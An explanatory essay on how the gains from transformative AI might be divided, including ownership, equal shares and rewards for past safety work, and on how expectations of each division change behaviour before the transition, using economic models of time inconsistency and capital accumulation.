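# Fair distribution of the gains from transformative AI and its effect on incentives before the transition

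## What would be divided, and why the question arises before the transition

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it comes, it could make the world many times richer, and someone will have to decide who receives what. Proposals range from leaving all the gains with whoever owns the machines to giving every living person an equal share. The choice matters before the transition because people who expect a particular division may act on it years ahead, for example by buying shares in AI companies or trying to beat a rival laboratory.

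The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 used it for AI that would bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economists often mean something narrower. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, quote Karnofsky but define transformative AI as software that lets machines, unaided, perform every economically valuable task better than people can. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same definition. AI could meet Karnofsky's definition but not this narrower one if it transformed society and still left people a good deal of paid work. Less income would then change hands than the economic models below predict.

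The transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and takes over most economically valuable work. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe it as the move from an economy in which human intelligence is the scarce input to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. It need not be quick, since they identify physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption as bottlenecks that more machine intelligence does not remove. Growiec and his co-authors call AI's economic effects so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, which they attribute to firms not yet having reorganised their work. A slow transition gives people more time to act on what they expect to follow.

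An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims it was meant to have. This definition leaves open whose aims those should be, so an AI that faithfully serves one billionaire would count as aligned. Most discussion of fair division assumes alignment, because without it people might have little left to share. Growiec and colleagues model income that an autonomous AI keeps for itself the same way as income that flows to foreign owners, since the domestic population loses the income in both cases.

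### Why income would move from workers to owners

Most people live mainly on what they earn by working, and the ability to work is spread fairly evenly because each person has only one brain. Capital is more concentrated because people can accumulate it without limit and leave it to heirs. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues, citing Trammell and Patel, report US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They expect the ownership of AI to be more concentrated still, since few firms can pay to train the best models. A shift of income from work to capital would therefore raise inequality even if no one's holdings changed.

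Their model shows when the shift happens. Output depends on physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and on cognitive work, which people and AI both supply:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Here Y is output, K physical capital, H human cognitive work and AI the work of AI systems. Nothing can be produced without both physical capital and cognitive work to direct it. The share of income that goes to human work depends on how H and AI combine inside G. As long as people must operate AI, human work is the scarce input and keeps a substantial share of income, however good AI becomes. Once AI can do every essential task alone, it can replace human work and its supply grows faster. The hardware that runs AI then becomes the scarce input, and the share of income that goes to the owners of computers and robots rises towards 100%.

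Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar end by another route. He assumes that computers can eventually replicate every kind of human work at some finite cost in compute (computing power), and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Human work is then worth the compute that it saves. In the simplest case, where growth requires all the kinds of work that people do, output becomes a plain sum:

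Y = A × (Q + L)

Q is the economy's compute, L is human work measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A converts compute into output. If L is 10 and Q is 90, labour earns 10% of all income. If Q then grows to 9,990 while L stays at 10, wages stay the same but labour's share falls to 0.1%.

Restrepo's own figures are more extreme. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, a single human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, and the possible long-run total at 10⁵⁴. Fortune (2026) quotes his conclusion that "most income will accrue to owners of computing resources", but wrongly gives 10¹⁸ as the total for all human brains.

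Neither model shows that workers must become poor. Restrepo expects wages to stay positive and, on average, to exceed those of the earlier economy. But labour's share of income dwindles, and that share is the main way most people now benefit from economic growth. The result also assumes that machines can come to do every essential task and that compute keeps growing. If either assumption failed, labour would keep a larger share.

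### How much there could be

Energy is a convenient measure of the resources that would be divided, because computers, robots and factories all run on it. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or about 2,400 watts per person.

| Source of energy | Power in watts | Multiple of present human use |
|---|---|---|
| Present human use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight arriving at the top of Earth's atmosphere | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 9,000 |
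| Total output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | about 20 trillion |
| All the stars of the Milky Way | roughly 10³⁷ | about 5 × 10²³ |

Five per cent of the sunlight in the second row would come to about a million watts for every person alive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if computers ever matched its efficiency, that power could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains per person. Almost all of the Sun's light misses Earth, however, and far more resources lie beyond Earth than on it. If the Sun's whole output were divided equally among roughly 8 billion people, each would get more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today. There are also at least hundreds of billions of other galaxies, though the expansion of the universe puts most of them permanently out of reach.

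These are physical ceilings and don't show when anyone could approach them. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that energy use growing by 2.3% a year rises tenfold each century, which Vinding cites in *The future of growth* when discussing the limits to continued growth. At that rate, in about 400 years humanity would use as much power as Earth receives in sunlight, and in about 1,300 years as much as the Sun produces. An economy of self-reproducing machines might reach these levels much sooner, or growth might stop well short of them.

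Wealth on Earth also differs legally from the resources of space. Data centres, chips and company shares already have owners, so existing property law divides them by default, but nobody owns the energy and matter of the outer solar system. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a single country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab these unclaimed resources. People who want to divide them by some other principle would have to agree on it before that happens.

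### Satiable and linear preferences

Whether claimants need to fight over such large gains depends on what they want. A satiable preference, such as the wish for a long, healthy and comfortable life, can be almost fully met with a small share of resources. Someone with a linear preference values every added unit of resources equally. For example, a person who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist values the billionth star's resources as much as the first's.

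Suppose Ana and Ben have claims on 1,000 star systems. Ana's preferences are satiable, and one system gives her 99% of everything she could want. Ben's are linear, so each system gives him 0.1%. If Ana takes one system and Ben takes 999, she gets 99% of what she wants and he gets 99.9%. If they fight with even odds and the winner keeps everything, each can expect 50% on average, before counting the damage. If Ana's preferences were linear too, their percentages would add up to 100 however they divided the systems. An even split would give each of them 50%, the same as they could expect from fighting, so it would be better only because it avoids the damage.

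The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues for optimism about the first kind of situation. When resources expand greatly, a claimant whose wants are satiable gains little from taking a grossly unequal share and risks a ruinous conflict by trying. A division that others regard as reasonably fair is more likely to win their support. Ordinary material wants seem to be satiable in this way. If output grew a hundredfold and governments remained willing to redistribute the same fraction of it, a person who lived entirely on public support would have about a hundred times as much as now.

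But one person can hold preferences of both kinds. Once abundance has satisfied the wish for comfort, the remaining disagreements may be over linear preferences about how many people should exist, what sort of lives they should lead, and which ideals should fill the galaxy. Disputes would then concentrate on space, where the quantities are largest.

Even so, linear preferences do not rule out gains from agreement. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which each member of a large group values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as another good that they all value. Acting separately, each spends everything on simulations of themselves. If they pool their resources to buy the shared good, each gets a million times more of it than they could buy alone, and so does a thousand times better by their own standards. This result depends on there being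 a good that all of them value, and it is an open question whether people with opposed ideals would have one.

### Hubinger's question

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked, in a short post on the forum LessWrong, how humanity should divide its resources after a successful transition. He labelled the post "random philosophical musings", and it contains no formal model or data. Its contribution is to connect the later division with how people act now.

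His immediate answer is that people in that situation would have an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and should ask it what to do. He still discusses the question because he thinks the right division depends partly on the incentives it creates for people beforehand. A later decision can influence earlier behaviour only through people's predictions of it, and they are unlikely to predict something they haven't thought about. So if the division is to encourage good behaviour before the transition, people have to discuss it beforehand.

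Hubinger adds that he sometimes reasons this way himself and believes many others do so implicitly, for instance when they consider amassing wealth or gaining control over current AI systems. He also mentions impact certificates, which represent credit for a good deed and can be sold to a later funder.

He considers four candidate rules:

- Under prior control, people receive resources in proportion to what they already controlled, above all AI systems, or to the power they could bring to a fight.
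- Under equal shares, every person alive at the time receives the same amount.
- Under impartial value, aligned AI takes charge of all resources and uses them wherever they do the most good, without special regard for people who already exist.
- Under past contributions, people receive resources in proportion to the good they did for society, as judged in hindsight.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economic model of households that await the transition, uses a single number, λ, to set how control over AI labour depends on wealth. At λ = 0, every household gets the same amount. At λ = 1, which is one version of prior control, a household that is 10% richer when transformative AI arrives gets 10% more AI labour. Values between 0 and 1 give intermediate rules, and values above 1 concentrate AI labour further among the rich. Rules based on impartial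 value or past contributions can't be expressed through λ, because neither depends on what a household owns.

Hubinger would not want an aligned AI to carry out any of the four as it stands. He thinks some combination of impartial value and past contributions is the best of them, and he expects a superintelligence to find something better.

Leaving the decision to a superintelligence may settle less than he hopes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) grants that AI could clear up factual disputes and errors of reasoning, but doubts that people would then agree on what is best. People's values may look similar today because they have reflected on them so little, and could diverge with further reflection. People might also consult AI advisers trained in different ways, or not care to follow the advice. Someone would still have to choose which system to ask and what authority its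 answer has.

Three questions about dividing the gains from transformative AI are easy to confuse: which division is just, which is likely, and which is useful for people to expect. For example, equal thirds may well be the just way to divide a widow's estate among her three children. If she dies without a will, the likely division is whatever the law prescribes. But the most useful division to expect might favour the child who looks after her, because that prospect would bring her help while she needs it.

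Hubinger touches on all three in his post. Impartial value is close to what he considers right. He argues that prior control and equal shares would come about only if developers got alignment partly right, which he thinks is a narrow range of outcomes. He therefore advises people who care about their own future wealth to plan for rewards for past contributions. He also likes the incentives of that rule best and calls it a good message for people to pick up. Because he hopes people will believe his forecast, it needs support that doesn't depend on that hope. An expected reward changes behavior only among people who think they will receive it.

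## How an expected division changes what people do beforehand

People who expect a particular division rule (a principle for who receives which share) compare the actions open to them by what each would bring under it, and then act. Someone who cares only about their own share would compare actions by this product:

expected share = (chance of a good outcome) × (their share if it comes)

A good outcome here is a transition that leaves people alive and able to receive some of the gains, while a bad one leaves everyone with a share of zero.

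Suppose the gains from transformative AI will be divided among 100 claimants. One of them, an executive at an AI company, can spend the next few years either seizing control of AI systems or working on their safety. The chance of a good outcome is 80% if she seizes control and 81% if she works on safety. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much her choice can depend on the rule she expects for dividing the gains.

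| Rule she expects | Seizing control | Working on safety | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares follow control | 0.80 × 2% = 0.016 | 0.81 × 1% = 0.0081 | Seizing control |
| Everyone gets 1% | 0.80 × 1% = 0.008 | 0.81 × 1% = 0.0081 | Working on safety |

She is equally selfish in both rows. In the first, she would gain from seizing control even if it cut the chance of a good outcome to 41%, because 0.41 × 2% is 0.0082. The other 99 claimants would bear nearly all of the loss from that lower chance.

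A little doubt can reverse the result in the second row, because equal shares give her only a tiny reason to prefer safety. Suppose she is 98% sure of equal shares but thinks there is a 2% chance that shares will follow control. Her average share from seizing control is then 1.02%, and 0.80 × 1.02% is 0.00816, which is more than the 0.0081 from safety work. A rule that rewards safety work can still favor it under much more doubt. Suppose the rule would give her 4% for working on safety and 1% for seizing control. If she thinks there is a one in four chance that this rule will apply, and otherwise expects shares to follow control, both actions bring her an average share of 1.75%. Safety work is then the better choice because it makes the good outcome slightly more likely.

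The formula assumes her preferences are linear. If they are satiable, 1% might give her 99% of everything she wants and 2% might give her 99.5%. Then, even if shares follow control, working on safety is worth 0.81 × 0.99, or about 0.802, while seizing control is worth only 0.796. The formula also leaves out any concern for other people, which would favour safety under every rule. It therefore describes people who want a great deal for themselves, or for some cause of their own that can always use more resources.

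### Saving for a share of AI labour

Caleb Maresca works out the same mechanism for a whole economy in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In his model, households know that transformative AI may arrive in any given year and that AI labour will then replace theirs. If wealth determines who controls AI labour, a unit of capital brings its ordinary return plus a chance of a larger claim on all the wages AI labour will earn afterwards. Maresca calls the value of this claim the strategic premium. It rises with the probability that transformative AI arrives next year and with the weight the allocation rule gives to wealth.

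He takes his arrival dates from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. When every household expects the same amount of AI labour, the one-year interest rate starts at about 3% with either forecast. When households expect AI labour in proportion to their wealth, the rate starts at 9.85% with Cotra's forecast and 16.34% with Metaculus's, which puts more probability on the next few years. The rate is higher in this case because only capital counts towards the claim on AI labour, so someone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up part of that claim and wants a higher interest rate to make up for it.

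Saving changes even more. Households that expect equal amounts of AI labour run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be richer later. Households that expect proportional division initially save about 80% of the economy's output. Each gives up consumption to gain a larger share, but none gets one because they all start with the same wealth and save alike, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

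The direction of this effect is easier to trust than its size. Maresca calls these savings rates extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate them. He also assumes that all households hold the same beliefs, though he concedes that the average household probably doesn't think about AI as his two forecasting sources do.

Anecdotes from Silicon Valley fit the pattern. In *Why the tech world thinks the American dream is dying*, a January 2026 column in Mint, Tim Higgins repeats a remark by a young start-up worker who feared joining a permanent underclass, that "this is the last chance to build generational wealth". Elon Musk, who predicts an abundance in which money may lose its purpose, suggested that people don't need to save for retirement. They expect different divisions and so recommend opposite conduct. Yet Musk had insisted on a $1 trillion pay package from Tesla, which he defended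 as a way to keep control of the company. That would make sense if he expects control to matter even when money no longer does. But a few quotations can't show how common such reasoning is, and people also have ordinary reasons to want money.

### Why the reward comes too late

Once the transition is over, no reward can change what people did before it. Suppose a society promised a thousandth of its resources to the people who made AI safe. AI would already be safe when the reward was due, so the society could spend that share on hospitals or new worlds instead without losing any safety. If people foresee this, the promise will not motivate them.

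Economists call this time inconsistency: a policy that is best to announce beforehand stops being best to carry out once people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the problem its standard form. They compare a policymaker who commits to a plan at the outset with one who decides afresh in each period. In words, the full value of a later policy has two parts:

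value of the policy = (its effect, given what people have already done) + (its effect on what they do beforehand, because they expect it)

A policymaker who decides afresh ignores the policy's effect on people's earlier conduct, since that conduct is already fixed. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given past decisions and the assumption that later policymakers will choose in the same way. They prove that such a policy is worse than the best plan unless people's earlier conduct doesn't depend on the later policy, or changes in that conduct don't affect the final result.

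The classic illustration is a capital levy, a one-off tax on capital. It seems an ideal tax because it falls on wealth people have already saved, so it can't discourage the saving. *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design* (Chari, 1988) shows the problem with it in a simple model adapted from one by Stanley Fischer. People start with some goods, which they can consume or save at a profit. Later they work, and the government must raise a fixed sum by taxing savings and work.

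Suppose each person starts with 100 units, savings grow by 20%, and the government needs 150 units per person. The government's best plan is to promise to take one sixth of all savings. A saver then keeps 100 of the 120 units, the same amount as from consuming everything at once, and Chari assumes that people who are indifferent will save. The government collects 20 units per person from savings and needs only 130 from work.

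But once people have saved, the government does better to take all 120 units and collect only 30 from work, because taxing existing savings doesn't discourage anything, while taxing work discourages people from working. People expect this, so nobody saves, and the government must collect all 150 from work. They end up worse off than under the promised tax, even though the government was acting only in their interest.

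No one in this example is greedy or foolish, and Chari's government has exactly the same aims as its citizens. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, likewise stresses that Kydland and Prescott's result holds even in a society of identical households, whose interests do not conflict.

A patent, another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, is closer to a reward for safety work. An inventor works in the hope of a temporary monopoly. Once the invention exists, the public would gain most if everyone could copy it freely. Few people propose abolishing patents for that reason, because they can see that inventors would stop inventing. Kydland and Prescott make the same point about taxing the "excessive" profits of oil companies. Supporters of such a tax are right that it can't affect past drilling, but companies that expect another one will drill less in future.

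Their example of a flood plain shows how the problem can also protect bad conduct. A government wants nobody to build houses there and announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build. Someone who seizes control of AI systems might reason in the same way. A society could declare in advance that it will never recognise such control and still later prefer to buy off the holder rather than risk a fight. The executive would then give more weight to the first row of the table than to anything she had heard about equal shares.

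Whether an expected levy does harm, and how much, depends on what it discourages. If investors expect society to take most of the gains from AI, they may build fewer of the data centres and power plants that everyone would have benefited from. They may also drop out of the wasteful kind of contest that Maresca describes, in which extra saving gains nobody a larger share. Expecting that nobody will pay for safety work does harm, unless the work it discourages only looked useful.

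### What happened when governments levied capital

Governments have tried capital levies many times, mostly around wars. In *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, Eichengreen found that a levy need not, in theory, reduce saving, even if the government can't guarantee that it will never impose another. This holds if people fully anticipate the circumstances that would trigger the levy, outsiders can verify those circumstances, and the government has no control over them. A levy that only a lost war could trigger would then work somewhat like an insurance premium. In practice, Eichengreen argued, owners delay the levy and move their capital abroad in the meantime.

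The Economics Observatory recounts several examples. Levies in Germany and Austria after the First World War set off large capital flight. In Hungary in the 1920s, a coalition of large landowners and small farmers forced a quick repeal. Italy imposed a second levy in 1937, this time to arm for a future war, and both Finland and the Netherlands levied capital twice. Each repetition gave owners reason to doubt the next promise that a levy would happen only once. *Discussion* (2011), a published comment on Eichengreen's paper, describes the same worry as a problem of time inconsistency, in which governments will be tempted to use the tax again and people will foresee that.

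This record supports the theory only loosely. Owners who send money abroad before a vote are reacting to a tax they expect, which shows that expectations matter but not that governments always break their word. There are also few detailed studies. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026), on the French levy of 1945, argues that economists have paid too little attention to capital levies and notes that Eichengreen's pessimistic survey has been especially influential among policymakers.

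Eichengreen's three conditions would be hard to meet for a levy or reward due when transformative AI arrives. People disagree about what would count as its arrival, and a company that would owe money at that point could deny that it had arrived. Governments and AI companies also have some control over when it arrives.

### Law, reputation and precedent

A society can try to limit its own later choices. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules that the public can understand, so that everyone notices when a policymaker breaks them. They also suggest that changes to tax and monetary rules should take effect only after two years. In an aside, they argue that even workers who controlled the government might choose a constitution that stopped them from expropriating capitalists, because capitalists would then save more and wages would rise.

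According to Chari, delay helps because a government that must set next year's tax this year chooses before people have decided how much to save, so it must consider how they will respond. In his simplest model, a delay of one period works as well as a binding promise, though he notes that this exact result depends on capital not accumulating.

The delay would have to be much longer to protect a reward for safety work, because a researcher might do the important work ten or twenty years before payment. A two-year delay would give later voters plenty of time to cancel the reward. Ordinary courts may also be unable to enforce the law against whoever controls the most capable AI systems after the transition.

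If most future wealth reaches people as a windfall after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds), they might want to trade parts of it in advance. But Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* notes that common law typically doesn't enforce contracts over future income. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* raises the possibility that institutions could commit early to honouring such deals, helped by AI arbitration tools and perhaps legal precedents.

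A government's concern for its reputation can partly substitute for a law that binds it. In another version of Chari's model, the government and the public face the same choice every year indefinitely. People keep saving as long as the government has kept its word, and stop for good if it ever takes everything. Suppose the government would gain 10 units once by breaking its word, then lose 2 units in every later year. If it discounts the future at 10% a year, the later losses are worth 20 units today, so it keeps its word. At 25%, they are worth only 8, so it breaks its word.

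Reputation can't restrain the government if everyone knows which year is the last. In that year the government has no reputation left to protect, so it will take everything, and people who expect this will not save. Restraint the year before can't change that, so the government has no reason for it then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first. The transition may be a last year of this kind, because if humanity needs people to make AI safe only once, it gains little afterwards from a reputation for rewarding them.

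Reputation might still matter for two reasons. First, Chari cites a result by David Kreps and others that every government has an incentive to build a reputation if the series of years is long enough and people see even a tiny chance that the government will keep its word in the last year for no selfish reason. The transition may offer few rounds in which to do so, however. Second, cooperation may continue after the transition. People who will later settle other star systems, or divide them with rivals, may want others to trust their promises, so they have more to lose by cheating the researchers who helped them.

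Governments can draw the wrong lesson from precedent. In Chari's model, many patterns of behavior can sustain themselves, including one in which the government takes all capital in odd years and keeps its promises in even years. Under that pattern, taking capital in an even year would destroy people's trust and end saving altogether, but an observer who had seen them tolerate the tax in odd years might expect it to do no harm. A government that taxed one AI company's windfall without visible damage could make the same mistake about taxing the next. Chari advises debating policy changes at length in public, so that governments learn what people expect and people learn what governments intend. Hubinger gives a similar reason for discussing the division of resources before the transition.

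### Rewarding people who foresaw the reward

Law and reputation both change what the later decision-maker stands to gain. Another approach is to ask whether a rational decision-maker would need such an incentive.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a selfish traveller stranded in a desert. A passing driver, equally selfish, will take him to town only if she believes he will pay her when they arrive, and she is good at telling whether people mean what they promise. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. The driver therefore gives him the ride if he is the kind of person who would pay anyway, and otherwise leaves him to die.

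Paying is the better policy even if the driver judges people only slightly better than a coin toss would. Suppose the traveller values his life at $1,000,000, the ride costs $1,000, and the driver judges people correctly with probability a. A traveller who would pay can expect a × $999,000, while one who would refuse can expect (1 − a) × $1,000,000, so paying is better whenever a exceeds about 0.5003. If the driver's guess has no connection with what the traveller would do, refusing is better.

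Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, turns this into a general principle. Under most theories of rational choice, the traveller should pick the act with the best consequences given what he now knows, including that he is already safe in town. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation, so it pays the driver. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, it still counts a policy's effect on earlier conduct after that conduct is over.

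In the transition, whoever controls the resources afterwards would likewise reward people who helped because they predicted the reward. Hubinger calls this connection acausal influence. People beforehand predict what a later decision-maker would do, much as the driver does by reading the traveller's face, and act on that prediction, so nothing has to travel back in time.

How much such a decision-maker should offer in rewards depends on how much difference the policy makes, but even a small effect on conduct could justify enormous rewards. Suppose the prospect of rewards would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 80.1%. Judged from before the transition, and with the rewards counted as a pure loss, the policy is worthwhile if they take up less than about 0.125% of all resources. If those resources were the Sun's whole output, 0.125% would be about 24 billion times the power that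 humanity uses today.

This argument justifies the policy only if people's conduct depends on that policy. The comparison with the traveller is weak here because the driver can see him, but nobody can inspect a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. People today have to predict its behavior from arguments about how such a system would reason and what its developers seem to want. They may also expect a reward out of wishful thinking, which would persist whatever the later decision-maker was going to do. And if no one today expects a reward, an updateless decision-maker has no reason to give one, so that expectation would prove correct too.

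The argument also implies, oddly, that a researcher who worked on safety because she had read about future rewards has a stronger claim than one who did the same work out of kindness and expected nothing. Someone moved by gratitude or ordinary fairness would treat the two alike or prefer the second. Those motives could also lead people to keep the promise without any special theory of rational choice, and they are easier to predict because they are familiar. The strategic argument adds most if the later decision-maker lacks these motives.

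### Doubt, impatience and death

All these answers depend on people being able to predict the rule and caring about what it will bring them. Their predictions can be imperfect, and Kydland and Prescott require only that people have some idea of how policymakers will respond to circumstances. But people must be able to predict how the rewards would differ between the actions they are considering. A researcher may feel sure that posterity will reward "doing good" and still have no idea whether it would prefer that she publish a result or keep it secret.

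People may also understand a rule but doubt that it will be followed. Rules differ in how much doubt they can withstand, and in the executive's case a 2% doubt about equal shares was enough to make her seize control. Promising a larger reward can offset more doubt, but only up to a point, because preferences are satiable. If 1% of the resources would meet almost all of a person's wants, that person will not work much harder for 10%.

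If safety work is rewarded only after the transition, impatient people will lean towards seizing control instead, because control usually pays beforehand as well, through salaries, dividends and shares that the owner can sell. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a reward due in 30 years counts for about 41% of its full value today. If control also brought rewards only after the transition, discounting would shrink both rewards by the same factor and leave the choice unchanged.

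The prospect of dying first affects the choice in a similar way. A 70-year-old who expects the transition in 25 years will probably not live to see it. Under existing law, her shares in an AI company would pass to her children, but an equal division among the people alive at the transition would give her nothing. A reward for past contributions would influence her only if she expected it to go to her heirs or to a cause she had chosen.

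If the danger of dying comes from AI itself, safety work that raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 81% also raises the executive's own chance of survival by a percentage point, whatever share she receives. If she mostly wants to live, this gain may matter more to her than any difference between the rules. Hubinger advises selfish people who think disaster is likely to focus on reducing the risk. The expected division matters most to people who feel fairly confident of surviving, or who think their own work will hardly affect the danger.

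### If a superintelligence will decide

If an aligned superintelligence is to choose the division, as Hubinger suggests, holding opinions about it now might seem pointless, because they are unlikely to affect the decision.

Present opinions could matter even if the superintelligence ignored them, because discussion changes what people expect it to choose. If discussion makes their predictions more accurate, its eventual choice has more influence on what they do now. Persuading people to expect a reward may also change their behaviour, but it misleads them if the superintelligence was never going to give one.

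Greater intelligence would also not remove the time inconsistency. The government in Chari's model was benevolent and predicted its citizens' behaviour correctly, yet it still taxed away their savings. Similarly, a superintelligence that always chose what would do the most good from then on might give resources to former safety researchers because they would use the resources well, but not in return for their past work. People who expected this would have no selfish reason to try to earn a reward from it.

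An updateless superintelligence, or one instructed to honour earlier promises, would choose differently. Which kind exists after the transition depends partly on what its developers build and what aims they give it. They make those choices before the transition, when other people's opinions can still influence them.

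## Division in proportion to prior wealth or power

The gains from AI could be divided in proportion to prior wealth without anyone choosing it, if existing property law simply stayed in force while AI took over the work. Scott Alexander explains how on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a reply to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. Today a person with little money can become rich by working or by founding a company. Once AI does both better than people can, only those who already own something can get richer. Everyone also has access to AI investment advisers of about the same quality, so they all earn about the same rate of return.

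Suppose one woman enters the transition with $100,000 and another with $100 million, and all investments then grow a thousandfold. They end up with $100 million and $100 billion. The second is still 1,000 times richer, and the first has no way left to catch up.

Today money can't reliably buy success, because gifted people are scarce, hard to recognise and often committed to their own projects. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had far more money, yet SpaceX pulled well ahead. But anyone who can pay for the computers can copy an AI engineer, so outsiders with talent but no money would lose their main advantage over rich incumbents.

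Governments might also redistribute less. Alexander summarises an argument that rich democracies redistribute partly because national strength depends on an educated workforce, which can then demand a share of the wealth. If AI supplied that strength, governments would lose this reason to look after their citizens, though old democracies might keep doing so for a while.

Freezing everyone's share of wealth need not leave anyone poor. Giving $500,000 to each of 8 billion people would cost $4 quadrillion. American billionaires could pay for this with 1% of their wealth if that wealth first doubled about 16 times, growing some 65,000-fold. That would take 16 years if their wealth doubled every year, but about 375 years if it grew 3% a year. If growth is fast enough, very modest generosity could end material poverty, but the billionaires would keep the other 99% of their wealth and the power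 that comes with it.

### Why the gaps might widen

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect wealth shares to grow more unequal rather than stay frozen. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality grows from generation to generation, unless redistribution or a shock such as a large war interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this claim was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

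Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past because capital has needed labour. Extra hammers are worth little without hands to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, each unit of it earns less and wages rise. If owners double their capital and the return on each unit falls by 60%, their total income from capital falls by 20%. If the return falls by only 10%, that income rises by 80%. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. As capital accumulates, its share of income falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence, at least for the United States, that substitution has not been easy. It would become easy if robots could use the hammers themselves.

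They argue that after full automation, income inequality would stabilize if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. They suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 for illustration. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Their figure is so high because the assets that would gain most from automation are company shares, and 42% of Americans own none. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

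Trammell and Patel doubt that people will save equally or earn equal returns. Small differences in saving matter a great deal when nearly all income comes from investments. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of its earnings while the other reinvests 80%. After a century the first family is about 5.5 times as rich as the second, and after two centuries about 30 times.

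Returns may differ even if everyone has an excellent AI adviser, because some investments are open only to the rich. Private companies, whose shares ordinary savers mostly can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. AI might reverse the trend by making such companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool. Trammell and Patel still think the gap in returns is unlikely to vanish.

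Attitudes to risk would matter too. An investment that triples the money half the time and loses all of it the other half has an average gain of 50%, but an investor who stakes everything on it year after year will almost certainly go bust. One who stakes a quarter of her wealth each year multiplies the total by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.75 in a bad one, so her wealth grows by about 6% a year in the long run. This is an example of the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything will eventually belong to people who start out rich, save most, invest in roughly this way and can bind their heirs to do the same.

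Countries would face a similar problem. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. If robots can do the work anywhere, plentiful labour no longer attracts investment, and each country's income per person stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

### How far capital's share would have to rise

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100%. He describes two ways in which labour's share could fall to zero. Machines might become perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital might accumulate without limit while workers still earned something. The second requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, and a return on capital that stays high enough,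 however much capital exists, to cover depreciation and keep people saving. A shortage of land or energy could eventually push the return too low.

Rapid progress makes this harder because old machines quickly become obsolete. If savers want 4% a year and machines lose 8% of their value annually, a machine must earn 12% a year to be worth building. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips used for most AI, depreciate at 30% a year, which would raise the required return to 34%. Accumulation could therefore stop with capital's share at 60% or 70%.

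This would weaken the case for frozen shares, since people without capital could still save from their wages and some might catch up. But it would not restore the present balance. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that a large rise in capital's share would tend to increase inequality greatly even if many well-paid jobs remained.

Alexander adds that the widest gap may open between generations. If investments returned a thousandfold in the first year after automation, a person who received a basic income of $50,000 and invested half of it would have $25 million a year later. Someone who spent it all would have only the next year's $50,000. People born centuries later would have missed those early returns, so even the poorest people who invested at the transition might be vastly richer than them.

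### Legal ownership and the power to fight

Hubinger's rule of prior control covers both division by legal ownership and division by the power to fight, and the two can give very different results. Suppose the founder of an AI company holds 5% of its shares and pension funds hold the rest. She receives 5% of the profits if courts can still enforce the law, but she may take everything if she alone can command the company's AI systems and no court can compel her.

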